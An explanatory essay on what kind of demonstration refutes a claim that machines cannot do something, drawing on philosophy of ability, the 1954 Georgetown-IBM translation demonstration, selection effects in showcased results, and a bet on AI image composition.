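# What counts as a demonstration that refutes a "machines cannot do X" claim

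## What it means for a machine to be able to do something

People have claimed that machines cannot translate, reason, draw pictures on request or prove new theorems. The natural way to attack a claim that machines cannot do X is with a counterexample, a case of a machine doing X. This seldom settles the matter, because the person who made the claim can answer that the machine only appeared to do X, or that doing it once is not enough. The argument then turns to what it would take for the machine to be *able* to do X. Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a person to be able to do something, and some of their answers apply to machines too.

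### Four readings of one sentence

Take "machines cannot translate". Someone who says this may mean any of four things:

- The never reading: no machine could ever translate, whatever its design and however long people work on it.
- The type reading: no machine of a certain kind could. Perhaps a program that has learned only from text could not, while a robot that had lived among speakers might.
- The present-day reading: no machine that exists now can translate.
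- The reliability reading: no machine translates dependably, though one may turn out a good translation now and then.

On the never, type and present-day readings, the claim is that no machine in a certain class can translate, so one machine in that class that truly translates refutes it, just as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". A counterexample to the present-day reading also refutes the never reading, because the never reading covers all machines, including those that exist today. If somebody claimed in 1990 that no machine that existed then could translate, a machine built thirty years later does not show that they were wrong.

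The type reading also requires checking whether the machine in the counterexample belongs to the type, which has become harder to tell. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a modern AI agent consists of a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next) and a harness, the ordinary code around the model that writes its prompts, calls tools and runs the whole process in a loop. Suppose somebody says that language models cannot multiply ten-digit numbers, and an agent multiplies two such numbers by passing them to a calculator. The agent did the multiplication, but the language model alone did not, so whether this refutes the claim depends on which of the two the speaker meant, and often the speaker had not thought about it.

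The reliability reading works differently because it has a number in it, even if nobody states the number. Let *s* be a system's success rate and *t* the reliability threshold, the rate a system must reach before people will say that it can do X. The claim is that *s* < *t* for every system. One success shows that *s* is greater than zero, and a system that succeeds one time in a hundred satisfies that perfectly well. So a single case, however genuine, leaves the reliability reading where it was. (What *t* should be is a separate quarrel, and the answer varies with what a failure costs.)

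People switch between the readings because their evidence is nearly always about existing machines, while the conclusion they want is about all machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as having a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing something really new. He noticed that they rarely gave a reason, and he suspected they were relying on induction. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concluded that machines are like that in general. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children have met many people, but all of the same sort. A long record of failure is some reason to doubt the next machine, but only to the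 extent that it resembles the ones that failed.

Hardly anyone disputes that one counterexample would refute the claim that machines cannot do X. People disagree about whether a particular case is a true instance of a machine doing X.

### Doing it once

A machine that produces one excellent translation may still lack the ability to translate. Its success shows that producing the translation was possible, because whatever happens is possible. This principle is written A → ◇A in modal logic, which philosophers use to analyse possibility. The philosopher Anthony Kenny denied in 1975 that ability obeys the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) retells his example. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life, which shows that hitting it was possible. Yet he could not do it again if asked, and Kenny concludes that he does not have the ability.

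Kenny gave a similar example with a pack of cards. Anyone can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but it does not follow that they can pick a red card on request, or a black one (the pack is presumably face down). Likewise, a coin toss will always give either a right or a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and nobody takes this as progress towards getting it right. The dart player and the card picker both lack control over the result.

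In 2003, Alfred Mele distinguished two senses of "able", which makes it possible to keep both intuitions. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, because they did. An intentional ability also requires some control, though philosophers disagree about how much, and at least one has recently questioned whether this sense exists. If "machines cannot do X" is about simple ability, any success refutes it, even a fluke. Given enough time, a program that prints random letters could then refute "machines cannot write a sonnet", but this would not matter to either side of any real dispute.

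Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if observation could refute it, made a related point about evidence. He thought scientists should count a theory as refuted only when someone has found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not after a few stray observations. Others must be able to produce the effect again from a description. Kenny accepts that the dart player's hit took place and questions what it shows about him. Popper's requirement addresses whether the event happened at all, since people cannot rule out a misreport or a trick if nobody can repeat it.

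Popper's demand for repeatability sometimes requires the machine to do X twice. But when anyone can check the output, as with a written proof, repeating the check is enough, and the machine doesn't have to write another proof.

### Kevin and the vases

Kenny's example rules out one account of ability but does not supply another. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer an account designed for machine learning, with language models as the main case.

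The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents and allows objects only dispositions, such as a glass's disposition to break. Someone who adopts that usage and thinks that no machine is an agent can say "machines are not able to do X" for every X, whatever machines go on to do. No demonstration could refute this, and none is needed, because the speaker has only told us how they use a word. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) avoids the problem by treating the abilities of artificial systems as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning standing tendencies to succeed in more than one sort of situation. A machine can have these without being an agent, so this definition leaves open whether language models are agents.

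Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The obvious test is to hand him some vases and compare his verdicts with the known answers. The choice of vases and the rule for what counts as a right verdict together form an operationalisation of the ability. The background conditions are everything else about the test, such as the lighting, how long Kevin may look, and whether he may pick up a vase and feel the glaze. For a machine, the equivalent of these conditions is the test setup, which includes the prompt, tools, time, number of attempts and supporting software.

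The line between the machine and its setup is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin define the model as only its core function, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. They treat the software that cuts text into tokens and the rule for picking one of the scored candidates as part of the setup, but admit that this is a convention. They hold that anything the testers keep fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model, and that people who chain many calls to a model together in complicated ways have in effect made a new model. The agent with the calculator would then be a different system from the language model inside it, and a claim about one would not automatically apply to the other.

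Harding and Sharadin find three faults in the simplest possible test of ability, and they turn each into a requirement that an account of ability has to meet. In this test, Kevin is handed one vase in one room, and whether he gets it right decides whether he has the ability.

The obvious problem is that a single success can be luck. Kevin will be right about one vase half the time by guessing, so the testers want to know whether he is right over a range of vases. To illustrate the need for reliability, the two philosophers invent a model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of giving the same answer to a question as any language model has ever given. If succeeding once were enough to count as being able to do something, UNIFORM would be able to do anything that can be done in text.

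With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, the chance that UNIFORM prints one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 50,000¹⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Nobody should attribute a correct paragraph to luck. But luck is a very serious alternative explanation when answers are short, such as yes or no, one of four options, or a small number. How much reliability is enough depends on the ability. For something harmful, such as writing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin note that people may worry if a model does it in any situation at all.

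The next requirement is that an ability can persist through a failure. Kevin may know his vases and still get one wrong because the room is dark or he is distracted. Following Noam Chomsky, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, which may or may not show that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, but she is still able to sink putts like that.

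This distinction is especially important for language models, because their performance depends so much on the setup. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, or asking the model to reason step by step, raises scores on many tasks. Prompts known as jailbreaks get a model to answer questions that its developer has trained it to refuse. In each case, the model itself is the same when it fails and when it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin infer that the model had the ability all along and that the testers have got better at bringing it out.

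Kevin can also be right about every vase, every time, and still lack the ability. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels, and remember them. Or he may be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. The first case resembles contamination in machine learning, where test answers or close equivalents are in a model's training data. The second resembles a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers for reasons unrelated to the ability. Such successes are not evidence of the ability, and a good account should explain why and help testers spot them. Harding and Sharadin call this requirement, their third, non-coincidence.

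They deny that Kevin has the ability only because there is some possible case in which forgery detection and the substitute would give different verdicts. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, or if wear really did mark out every forgery, they would say that he can detect forgeries. An auctioneer who only ever handled vases that Kevin had seen could also sensibly employ him. Kevin would have the ability in that auction house but not in general. That may be all an employer needs, but his success there would not refute the general claim that "Kevin cannot detect forgeries".

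### The definition and its test

Put together, the account is this. A model is able to do X if there is at least one test setup in which the following is reliably true over a range of questions: whenever the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, the model does X. Roughly, in symbols,

able(X) ⇔ ∃B such that, for nearly all questions q, attempt(q, B) → success(q, B)

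where B is a setup. The ancestor of this is a proposal that goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, that a person is able to do something just in case they would do it if they tried. "Directed at X" stands in for trying. Harding and Sharadin use the word "try" as shorthand, and say that nothing hangs on whether a machine really tries to do anything.

We then need a way to tell whether an output is directed at X. They propose a two-part behavioural test. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and it should stay the same when only the wording changes.

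Suppose a tester asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it prints 57. If the model is adding, the output should change to 58 when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and it should still be 57 when the tester rewords the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34".

There are two other ways to get the same 57. In one, the tester tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. Changing 23 to 24 then makes no difference, so the output fails the first part of the test. The better explanation is that the model is repeating a number from its instructions, which the tester can confirm by changing that number and checking that the output changes to match. In the other, the tester tells the model to output a random whole number from 50 to 60. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will then usually change the output, which fails the second part. Because the range contains eleven numbers, the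 model will output 57 again about once in eleven tries, so it helps to reword the question more than once.

None of this checks whether the answer is correct. A model that replies 59 to 24 + 34 has passed the first part of the test because its output changed with the numbers, though it may be adding badly. The definition is meant to separate attempts from successes, and this changes how ability is scored. Harding and Sharadin would have a tester write many questions, run them under several setups, discard the outputs that don't count as attempts by a test fixed beforehand, and measure the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model gets 100 sums, refuses or goes off topic on 40 of them, and is right on 54 of the remaining 60. It has answered 54% of all the questions correctly, but on this account the figure relevant to its ability is the 90% it got right among those it attempted.

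That could be too generous. If a model attempted only three sums out of a hundred and got all three right, its perfect success rate would mean very little, and Harding and Sharadin themselves warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. A user who needs the sums done also has no reason to overlook the refusals. But the distinction between trying and being able explains how a developer can train a model to stop producing hate speech and then find that an odd prompt brings it back, since the training changed how often the model tries and left the ability in place.

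The two philosophers admit that their test has several limits. It looks only at behaviour, so it cannot separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in every setup. They suspect that it may be unable to distinguish "genuine" understanding of language from sensitivity to which words tend to occur together, and they think that an answer may require looking inside the model. Even when behaviour does differ, it never fully settles which explanation is best. The test also does not specify how much rewording ensures that a model is no longer drawing on a memorised text.

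The test has another limit, which affects the sentence this section began with. Harding and Sharadin write that for some abilities, including translation, every change to the input matters. If so, the half of the test that requires indifference to wording cannot be applied. This seems slightly too strong. A tester can leave the passage alone and reword the request, from "translate this into French" to "put this into French", and the translation should stay the same. But a memorised translation would also stay the same, so passing would prove very little. To learn more, the tester has to change the passage itself, and someone who knows both languages has to judge whether the translation changed in the right way.

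The definition also has trouble with a hypothetical model trained so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and then by the definition it has an ability that most people would say the training had removed. Older accounts of human ability face the same objection. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot choose to. Harding and Sharadin mention, without endorsing, a repair that requires the model to have some action practically available to it that would lead to its doing X. The case has little bearing on most impossibility claims, since people who say that machines cannot translate do not mean that machines refuse.

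This account depends most on the phrase "best explained", and a sceptic and an enthusiast can still disagree about how it applies. But the account narrows their disagreement. A sceptic who says that the model "isn't really adding" now has to say what else it is doing. That rival explanation will usually predict that the model should get some question wrong, and someone can test the prediction by asking the model that question.

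### Whether the test is a test of X

The account so far takes the operationalisation for granted, but a model can pass every check above on questions that have little to do with the disputed ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If the testers give Kevin only Yuan dynasty vases, his success is evidence of an eye for Ming forgeries only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike. Harding and Sharadin list the usual grounds for trusting a test: it looks like a match for the ability, it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and it does not simply duplicate tests of different ones. They emphasise a ground they think machine learning neglects, which is whether the test resembles the conditions in which people will actually use the ability. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) draw on the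 theory of psychological testing to express the general point as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I. A measurement M on a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, and whoever draws the inference has to state those assumptions and give evidence for them. Without that evidence, the test may be only a proxy, which a machine can pass without having the ability. In disputes over impossibility claims, both sides accept the machine's score and usually disagree about the assumptions.

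### Why failures count for less

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, being able to do X means that *some* setup works. Finding one setup in which a model reliably succeeds, with coincidence ruled out, is therefore enough to establish the ability. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a tester would have to show that *no* setup works, and nobody can try them all.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, wrote that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Sampling means running the model and reading its output. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and its response to a question depended heavily on the text before the question. When somebody showed him a failure, he often found that a better prompt removed it, so he concluded that one should ask whether any prompt works. He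 compared this to an intelligence test, on which a child is unlikely to do very well by accident but can easily do badly on purpose. A low score from a child who dislikes the examiner is therefore weak evidence of low ability.

Other GPT-3 users said much the same. arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about prompting, argues that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. It illustrates how much quality varies with the prompt using four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, each run five times. This is weak evidence, because the quality of a story opening is partly a matter of taste, but it agrees with the formal results on worked examples and step-by-step prompts.

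*Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* discusses a sharper case. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. If that answer is wrong, it will be wrong every time, even if the model would nearly always get the question right when the tester let it produce several varied answers and ranked them. Someone who runs the question a hundred times at temperature zero and reports a hundred failures has observed only one. Popper wanted repetition as a protection against flukes, but it doesn't protect against them here because the repeated trials all share the same flaw.

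Branwen's line needs qualifying on both sides. A success shows that knowledge is present only when something rules out luck, recall and help from the prompt, and being free to search for a prompt that works makes a lucky success much more likely. Suppose a tester asks ten yes-or-no questions and may try up to five prompts on each, stopping at the first right answer. A coin flipped in place of the model would get any one question right with probability 31/32, and all ten with probability (31/32)¹⁰, about 73%. Harding and Sharadin's definition excludes this kind of success because it requires a single setup that works across the range of questions, and requires that the outputs be attempts at X. If the prompt contains the answer, as in an instruction to output 57, the output fails the second condition even when it is correct.

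Repeated failures strengthen the case that a model cannot do X. Suppose a model that could do X would still fail a sensibly chosen setup 30% of the time. Five such setups would all fail with probability 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, so a tester who saw five failures would have good reason to doubt the ability. This calculation assumes that the setups fail independently. Five rewordings of a single prompt at temperature zero are far from independent, but different kinds of prompt, with and without worked examples or room to reason, come closer. The value of a reported failure therefore depends mostly on how varied and competent the attempts were, and a single output from a single prompt is weak evidence.

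Branwen's line can also be misused. Any failure can be met with "the right prompt would have worked", and a person who only repeats this makes the claim of ability as hard to refute as the vaguest impossibility claim. One working setup is enough to establish the ability, so it is fair to ask those who believe in it to find one. Until they do, a varied run of failures is the better evidence.

Even a long and varied run of failures mainly supports the present-day reading of the claim, that machines cannot do X now. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers built models to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly, and some researchers began to ask whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Low scores alone cannot show that they are, because one would first have to rule out more mundane explanations, such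 as too little data or data that omits the factors that matter. Moving from "every model so far has failed" to "no model could succeed" requires an argument about why the models failed, which the people on Turing's list tended to skip.

When a claim is about reliability or one fixed setup, most of the asymmetry between successes and failures disappears. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a particular translation system can handle discharge letters using the prompt and settings the vendor has locked. The hospital needs the success rate under those conditions, and failures matter as much as successes in measuring it. Evidence that another prompt would have done better doesn't help.

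## Single demonstrations chosen by the builder

If one working setup is enough to establish an ability, a builder can answer "machines cannot translate" by preparing one and inviting the press. Georgetown University and IBM did this in New York on 7 January 1954, when a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

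The demonstration was the idea of Léon Dostert, a Georgetown linguist who had set up the interpreting system at the Nuremberg trials. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the six linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them for the company's 701 computer. The vocabulary had 250 items (whole words, stems and endings). An operator who knew no Russian typed each sentence onto punched cards in Latin letters, and a printer produced the English a few seconds later.

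In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, John Hutchins, a historian of the field, reconstructs most of what the machine did from the dictionary entries that Garvin published in 1967. He counts 61 distinct sentences. Most are short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes", and the rest cover politics, law, military affairs and other general subjects. The team chose all the sentences, and the dictionary held only the vocabulary the sentences required, about four items per sentence.

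### How "ugl-" became "angle"

One of the reporters' favourite sentences was "Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu", which the machine rendered as "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The second word, *ugla*, was not in the dictionary as a whole. The program looked for the longest match and split the word into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*, which had these entries:

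| Item | First English option | Second English option | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121 | none | 25 |
| -a | of | (nothing) | 131 | 222 | 25 |

An item's first code determines which rule the program applies to it. The other two codes are labels that the program reads when a rule requires it to check neighbouring items.

1. The stem *ugl-* has the first code 121, so the program checks the second code of the item that follows. If that code is 221 it takes the first English option, and if it is 222 it takes the second. The ending *-a* has 222, so the program chooses "angle".
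2. The ending *-a* has the first code 131, so the program looks for a 23 in the third code of the item before it. It finds 25 instead. In that case the rule is to take the first English option, "of", and to reverse the order of the two items, which gives "of angle".

Another sentence in the demonstration contained *uglya*, which the machine translated as "coal". The stem was the same, so under the first rule the ending *-ya* had to carry the code 221.

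This part of the system reflects a real feature of Russian. The words for "angle" and "coal" have stems that look alike in this transliteration, but the endings *-a* and *-ya* distinguish them. The rule would have worked for *ugla* and *uglya* in sentences the team had never seen.

Other parts would have failed on a new sentence. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and as "constitutes" in "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". It chose between them by checking a code on the item just before the verb. Garvin had given "Vladimir" the code for "appears" and "law" the code for "constitutes". If a visitor had asked for "Vladimir yavlyayetsya vazhnim faktorom", meaning "Vladimir is an important factor", Garvin's codes would have made the machine print "Vladimir appears an important factor", even though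 every word of the Russian occurs in the team's own sentences.

Rival researchers complained that the machine had only retrieved whole sentences from its memory. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the machine used thirteen separate dictionary items to translate the sentence about the angle. But if someone adjusts the codes until a known sentence comes out right, the result is little better than storing the translation. Hutchins accepts the complaint for the general sentences and only in part for the chemistry ones. With more nouns in the dictionary, the machine could have translated many new sentences of the form "They produce X out of Y", but it could not have gone far beyond such patterns. Michael Zarechnak, who later worked at Georgetown, pointed out that the sample had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

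### What the reporters took it to prove

The press gave two reasons for believing what it saw, and both were weaker than they looked. The first was that the operator knew no Russian, so she could not have supplied the translations herself. But IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), explains that officials in Washington who knew no Russian had already produced the right translations by following the linguists' written instructions. Garvin had put the knowledge of Russian into the dictionary and the rules. The second reason was that no human mind intervened once the words had gone in, as Ubell (1954) told readers of the New York Herald Tribune in *It's all done by machine*. This was accurate, but only because the human work had been done beforehand.

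The second reason was the number of sentences the machine translated. According to Chemical Week's *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954), it then translated more than sixty others, which was meant to prove that the first was "no accident". Sixty successes are good evidence against luck, but they are no evidence about sentences the team did not choose, because the team could prepare for sixty sentences as thoroughly as for one.

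Dostert announced that those in charge considered it "definitely established" that translation by computer was feasible, and predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" it might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He was more careful elsewhere in the same release, saying that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, and calling the event a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew.

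The comparison with the Wright brothers is too generous, because their aeroplane flew through ordinary air, whereas the 701 translated only sentences that its builders had prepared it for. If "translate" means turning at least some Russian sentences into correct English by rule, the demonstration refuted both the never reading and the present-day reading of "machines cannot translate". If it means coping with whatever Russian a reader needs translated, as professional translators do, the demonstration refuted neither, and it provided no evidence against the reliability reading. Dostert had evidence that machine translation was feasible in the narrow sense, but he announced it in words that suggested the broader one.

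### Twelve years later

US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work over the following decade. They then asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, whether to continue. Its report, ALPAC (1966), found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee counted output as machine translation only if nobody had edited it. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the report, states that by this definition there had been no machine translation of general scientific text. It cites a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Those who read raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

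The committee also printed eleven sentences that it attributed to the 1954 experiment beside passages from four newer systems' translations of an article on space biology. The older sentences read better. One of the newer systems was essentially Georgetown's own, and it left many Russian words untranslated and translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The committee called the early translations of simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

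Hutchins objects that this comparison treated a showcase as a prototype. He is right that it cannot measure progress, because the two sets of texts were so different. The newer systems may well have been much better translators, since they were given an article that nobody had written a dictionary to fit. But the comparison does show how much a builder gains by choosing the text.

The ALPAC committee thought sudden success in machine translation very unlikely, but it said that nobody could rule it out and did not claim that machines would never translate. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

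Yngve and Dostert were both right about that. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that in the WMT evaluations, a yearly comparison of translation systems, the human reference translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but the best machine system beat it in all three pairs in 2024. The 1954 demonstration deserves little credit for Dostert being right, because the Georgetown group gave up the demonstration's coding scheme after examining it for a few months.

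### The arithmetic of selection

The Georgetown team fitted the machine to the inputs. A builder can also cherry-pick by running the machine many times without changing it, then showing the best result without reporting the other attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and

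P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 99% chance in a hundred. A builder who can make that many attempts will almost certainly have a success to show, even if the system is poor.

The audience's difficulty is that a much better system would produce the same show. Compare the 5% system with one that succeeds 90% of the time:

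| Attempts made | Chance that the 5% system has a success to show | Chance that the 90% system has one | How many times likelier with the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 18 |
| 10 | 40% | almost 100% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 1.01 |

A success is strong evidence for the better system if the builder made only one attempt, but it barely helps to distinguish the two systems if the builder made a hundred and showed the best. The output may be identical in both cases, so to judge how strong the evidence is, the audience needs to know *N*, the number of attempts, and preferably the number of successes as well.

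Showing more successes makes cherry-picking more laborious but does not prevent it. If a system translated 5% of Russian sentences well, its builder could try about 1,200 sentences and show only the sixty good translations. That would take a lot of typing on punched cards but very little work on a modern computer. There is no evidence that the Georgetown team selected its sentences this way, and it had no need to.

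Results can be cherry-picked without anyone intending it. If a hundred people each try a new model once and only the one who gets a striking result posts it online, that person can truthfully say it came on the first attempt, but it was still selected from a hundred attempts. The same applies to posted failures. A model that gets a task right 95% of the time will almost certainly fail at least once in a hundred attempts, and a picture of that failure is no better evidence about the model than a picture of one success.

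A program like the one in 1954 always gives the same output for the same input, so the builder has to vary the inputs. In that case, *p* is the share of inputs that the program handles correctly.

### When selection does no harm

Selection is harmless when the claim under attack is that no machine could produce even one example and anyone can check the example. If a program finds a correct proof on its thousandth attempt, the proof is just as correct as it would have been on the first. The 999 failures affect the cost, and they would matter to a claim about reliability. (How much people contributed to the proof is a separate question.)

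Selection is also harmless when the machine does it. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidate translations for each passage. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best. The user receives the winner without having to choose, so the success rate that matters is the whole system's, however many candidates it discards. If a person who knew both languages picked the winner, the success would belong partly to that person, and a user who knew only one of the languages could not repeat it.

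The two sides can also agree beforehand to count the best of a fixed number of attempts, as when a bet allows a program ten images for each description. Both sides then know how many attempts are allowed and can set the standard accordingly.

### Edited, staged and secretly human

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. A person draws, moves objects and talks, and a voice answers promptly, as if the model were watching and listening. In a note under the video, Google acknowledged that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Google told Bloomberg that it had made the video by prompting the model with still frames from the footage and written text.

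These edits are not equally serious. Shortening an answer hardly matters if the question is whether the model recognised a drawing, but cutting the delay matters if the question is whether it can hold a conversation. Replacing still pictures and written prompts with video and speech changes which ability the audience thinks it is seeing. In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures one after another, and the voice recognises rock, paper, scissors. Google's blog post about making the video showed that the actual prompt contained pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that it was a game. The model's answer was real and would count against a claim that machines cannot recognise a game from photographs, but it was no evidence that the model could follow a live scene without help.

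A builder can mislead an audience without editing anything. Hutchins describes a 1961 demonstration at a conference in Teddington, England, by a group under Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown. Her system produced excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, but the demonstrators refused every request to try it on another Russian text. Hutchins concludes that there had clearly been deception. A refusal can have innocent explanations, such as a small dictionary, but demonstrators with such a reason could have given it.

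An old way to fake a demonstration is to hide a person in the machine. From 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess-playing automaton, later known as the Mechanical Turk, that beat many of its opponents. A human player concealed in the cabinet chose the moves. The exhibition therefore did not refute the claim that "machines cannot play chess", although later machines did.

Human help can mislead even an audience that knows about it, if they underestimate how much it contributed. By the 1960s, several translation services had people correct the machine's output. In the physics test that the National Academies cite, an editor's corrections reduced the loss of comprehension from 29% to 13%, or by more than half. When the Georgetown project resorted to such editing in 1962, the corrected translation took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human one. Presenting the corrected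 text as the machine's achievement would have credited the machine with a great deal of human labour.

### What the builder has to disclose

A builder who offers a single demonstration as a counterexample has to disclose who chose the inputs, how many attempts there were, what anyone edited, and what people did before and during the run. Otherwise, the audience cannot tell which claim the demonstration refutes.

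By this standard, the 1954 demonstration was more open than its reputation suggests. IBM gave the vocabulary size and the number of rules, and said that Georgetown's linguists had submitted the sentences. It did not say whether the team had tried other sentences and dropped them. Somebody may also have adjusted the output. The printed translations have "by chemical methods" where the Russian noun is singular, which Hutchins takes as a sign of adjustment, though the change is trivial.

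The serious omission was that the dictionary contained only what the chosen sentences required. The New York Times report, reprinted in full in Hutchins (1994), *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, said that the scholars had first assembled a vocabulary covering seven broad fields, and that the messages fell within its range. A reader would naturally picture a small but general dictionary that could handle any sentence its words allowed. IBM could have corrected that picture by disclosing how limited the dictionary was.

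## A test agreed in advance: the bet on drawing composed scenes

A sceptic has no say in a test when the builder chooses the inputs, but a bet requires both sides to accept the terms before anyone knows the result. From June 2022 to June 2025, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had a bet with a commenter who goes by Vitor about whether AI would learn to draw what it was told.

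OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. Alexander wanted designs for stained-glass windows, so he asked it for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. One of the results was a creature half human and half raven. DALL-E 2 usually drew the things he named but got the relationships between them wrong. Researchers call the skill it lacked compositionality, which means combining parts into a whole as the description specifies. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these mistakes.

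Vitor thought this was naive. In *My Bet*, Alexander quotes his argument that DALL-E could not understand meaning when doing so required "an actual internal world model", roughly a representation of what things exist and how they fit together. Vitor called truly solving the problem "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. His claim was a type reading of "machines cannot draw what they are told", since it was about systems like DALL-E and left other designs open.

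### The terms

The two agreed to test the best image model available on 1 June 2025, with Alexander choosing which. As Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms, the model would have to draw five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
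- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten images of each scene. Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten was correct "in every particular" for at least three of the five scenes. Otherwise, Vitor would win. If they disagreed, the judge would be Gwern Branwen, the essayist who had argued that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge.

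Most of the scenes contain an unlikely detail. Normally, lipstick is on people, bells hang from llamas' necks, and basketballs are orange. A program that draws everything in the prompt in the most familiar arrangement will get these scenes wrong. DALL-E 2 made this mistake, tending to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

### Three years of scores

Alexander declared victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. People with access to unreleased models had run the prompts for him, and he thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, llama and farmer scenes correctly. Parti, another Google model, got two scenes right within the limit of ten images and a third on its eleventh. Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. The robot in the cathedral did not look much like a farmer, but he excused this because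 the original bet had not asked for a robot.

His readers protested. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI models, then had ten raters mark the pictures. Surge AI reported that nine accepted the best cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the bell looked like a globe, and they rejected the other three scenes. Surge also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, and nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral. This is a useful check on a judge who already knows the prompt, although people also leave things out when they describe a picture. Alexander withdrew his claim.

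In January 2024, five Surge AI raters marked ten images of each scene from each of two newer models, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They passed none of Midjourney's fifty images. DALL-E 3 drew the cat scene correctly nine times and the farmer scene twice, but got none of the other three right. It came close with the fox scene. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who had not seen the prompt mistook the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue.

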